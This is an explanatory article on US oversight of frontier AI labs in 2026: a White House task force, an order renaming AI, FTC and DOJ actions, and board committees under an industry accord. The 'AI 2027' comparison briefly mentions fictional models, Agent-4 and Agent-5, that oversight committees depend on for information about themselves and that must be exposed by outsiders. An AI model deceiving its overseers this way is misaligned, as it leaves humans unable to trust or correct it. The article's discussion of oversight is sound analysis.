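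Trump told the force to coordinate the government's work so that the United States keeps its lead in AI, and to handle relations with companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. It has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play in regulating it. Counting from the announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the board committees are supposed to have met.

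The force held its first meeting in mid-October. It adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState. Clayton said the members had also agreed on a way to make sure the companies carry out the accord. David Sacks, who had accused Amodei of frightening people about Mythos, co-leads the council that will write the risk studies.

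No public document gives the force power to inspect a lab, demand its records or stop a model. Its leaders have more power in their own jobs. Ferguson's agency can issue subpoenas, and Michael's department buys AI and can exclude suppliers. Clayton can order intelligence agencies to exclude a supplier under the 2018 supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. While negotiating with Anthropic, Michael wrote the memo that called it a security risk, so the company has reason to doubt that he would judge its compliance fairly.

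None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June and runs the testing unit CAISI. The force will therefore need Commerce's cooperation to use the government's strongest proven power over a model's release and to draw on much of the government's expertise.

Kupor has described a more active role for the government than the accord does. In an interview on 12 October, he said that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that the force was not "just going to sit around" until companies reported that they had done their work. But officials would need legal authority to check a company without its agreement, and the force had not publicly identified any by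 early December.

### An order to rename AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their communications. It gives companies no duties and changes no statute. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so it also covers many ordinary systems that make predictions or recommendations, such as programs that sort job applications.

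The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a proposed legal definition. The adviser had to say whether it should change, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and which other statutes would need amending. Only Congress could adopt the proposal. If it did, a narrower definition could remove some systems from existing AI laws, and a broader one could bring more companies under them. The order didn't require the proposal to be published, and the White House appears not to have published one as of early December 2026.

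Trump wants companies to use the term "super intelligence" too. After the midterm elections, he said the SEC would soon make it mandatory. The agency could pressure public companies through guidance or by questioning their filings, but a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and could be challenged as compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

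### The FTC inquiry

On 30 September, one day after the companies signed the accord, a senior FTC official confirmed an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Two weeks later, Axios reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC wants documents about their security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about their privacy policies. It also plans to seek testimony from top executives and later send demands to other AI companies, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

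The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a lab told customers that its safeguards were stronger than it knew them to be, that could count as deception. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can negotiate a settlement order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such orders often last 20 years, and some require regular outside assessments. An order of that kind could legally require one lab to have the external auditor promised in the accord.

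Consumer law is less useful for a model that a lab keeps in-house, because no customer has bought it or relied on claims about it. The FTC could still act over an internal model, but only once it had harmed consumers or was likely to.

Ferguson's two jobs also conflict. He leads an investigation of companies that, as a member of the force, he is supposed to help keep ahead of China. State officials don't have that conflict. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming it had violated consumer protection laws.

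### The Justice Department and Congress

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it, and its members come from the FBI and the antitrust, criminal, civil and national security divisions, among others. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's force.

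The memo treats the labs mostly as potential victims. Its goal is to protect America's lead in AI from foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. But the task force can also affect cases against a lab. If it asks, prosecutors must notify it before they seek charges or settle a case involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will also write guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, which prosecutors could use to decide how much credit a lab deserves for keeping the accord's promises.

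The department merged its January AI task force, which challenges state AI laws, into the new one. The same people will therefore coordinate any federal prosecution of a lab and lawsuits against states that regulate labs.

Congress had begun its own inquiries before either task force existed. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. More will probably follow in January, when Democrats take over the committees. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the committees will also examine how the AI companies have dealt with the Trump administration.

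A congressional committee can subpoena test results and question executives in public, but it can't order a lab to stop using a model. If an executive ignores a subpoena, the chamber can refer the case for criminal contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which often takes months or years.

### Compared with the Oversight Committee

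In *AI 2027*, the government gets seats on OpenBrain's Oversight Committee by amending the company's contract. The accord also creates committees to oversee dangerous models, but each company forms its own from members of its board.

| | Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* | Board committees under the accord | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it? | OpenBrain's leaders and several officials; in one ending, also the President and rival executives | Independent directors of the company | Officials |
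| What does it see? | Evidence about OpenBrain's newest internal model | Reports from the company's teams and external auditor | What companies and other agencies share |
| What can it stop? | OpenBrain's use of a model | Whatever the board lets it stop | Nothing on its own public authority |
| To whom does it answer? | No outside body, though the President has great influence | The rest of the board, and indirectly shareholders | Trump and Wiles |

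An independent director normally has no job at the company or close financial ties to it, but shareholders still elect that director. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to check his company's models. Directors generally have to serve the company and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider a public purpose, but the public can't sue them for getting that balance wrong.

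In 2024, OpenAI gave its board's safety committee the authority to delay a model's release. Under the accord, a board committee is responsible for making sure that the company fixes problems, but it doesn't need the authority to delay a release. Each board decides whether a problem is serious enough to stop training.

The officials in *AI 2027* can vote on whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because they sit in the same room as its executives. In the real arrangement, the directors receive the evidence, and officials hear about it only if a company tells them or an investigator demands it. This protects a lab from political interference. For instance, Clayton can't tell Anthropic's directors to drop a model just because Trump dislikes the company. But it also means six boards will each decide how much danger to accept, and no official has a right to compare their evidence.

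Seats on a committee don't guarantee good information either. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee's members rely on Agent-5 for information about itself, and in the slowdown ending, exposing Agent-4 takes outside researchers. The external auditors and embedded evaluators could play a similar role if the labs give them enough access and the boards listen to them, so they may matter more for safety than whether an official sits on the committee.

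### Self-policing or law?

At the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The companies know their models best and can change their controls within days, while a statute can take years to write or amend. Six competitors agreed to the accord in a single day, after Congress had spent most of the year arguing about a federal standard. If the companies meet the December and January deadlines, they will have auditors long before a new law could require them.

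Kupor adds that slowing down wouldn't stop other countries from advancing, because there is "no magical kill switch". That is an argument against a unilateral pause, but it is a weak objection to a law requiring outside audits, since a lab can keep training while an auditor examines its controls. An audit would slow a lab mainly if it found a serious problem, and then a delay might be worthwhile.

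Critics of self-policing want someone outside the companies to be able to enforce the rules. Representative Lori Trahan made this case before the accord existed. In remarks quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, she said that no federal law governed how companies build and test the most powerful models, no independent auditor verified their safety claims, and no agency had clear authority to intervene. She wanted regulators to enforce companies' safety frameworks, audits to be compulsory, and whistleblowers to be protected.

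The accord addresses only her point about auditors, and only for companies that keep their word. Earlier voluntary arrangements had similar gaps. The government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not cover every frontier company or make the results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A lab that falls behind its competitors is most tempted to cut back on safety, and a voluntary system lets it do so without permission. Some states already impose duties on large labs, but a federal law would apply nationwide and could draw on classified information.

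Kupor replies that developers are already accountable under existing laws, including product liability. The threat of a lawsuit does give a lab a reason to be careful, and the accord may make lawsuits easier to win by showing what a careful company does. But liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. If an AI caused a pandemic, the damages could far exceed everything its developer owned, so the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak to prevent it, whereas a regulator could act before the harm occurred.

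Other critics, including the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, see the review program that grew out of the June testing order as licensing without a statute. In their view, the government already has power over the labs, but the labs lack the published criteria and appeals that a good law would provide.

Not all the labs oppose government oversight. OpenAI argued in June that democratic processes should settle how to govern frontier AI. The company's paper *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that the government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons expertise that "no private company can replicate". An auditor hired by a lab can check whether the lab follows its own procedures, but may not know that a foreign intelligence service is trying to exploit a particular weakness.

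A law could keep most of the accord's structure. It could require the same four layers, let companies choose among government-approved auditors, and send serious findings to CAISI as well as the board. The FRONTIER Act already proposes compulsory audits and fines. The accord's signatories would struggle to call the principle unreasonable, since they have publicly promised to hire auditors. They could still object to the details, especially if auditors had to publish information that helped competitors or hackers.
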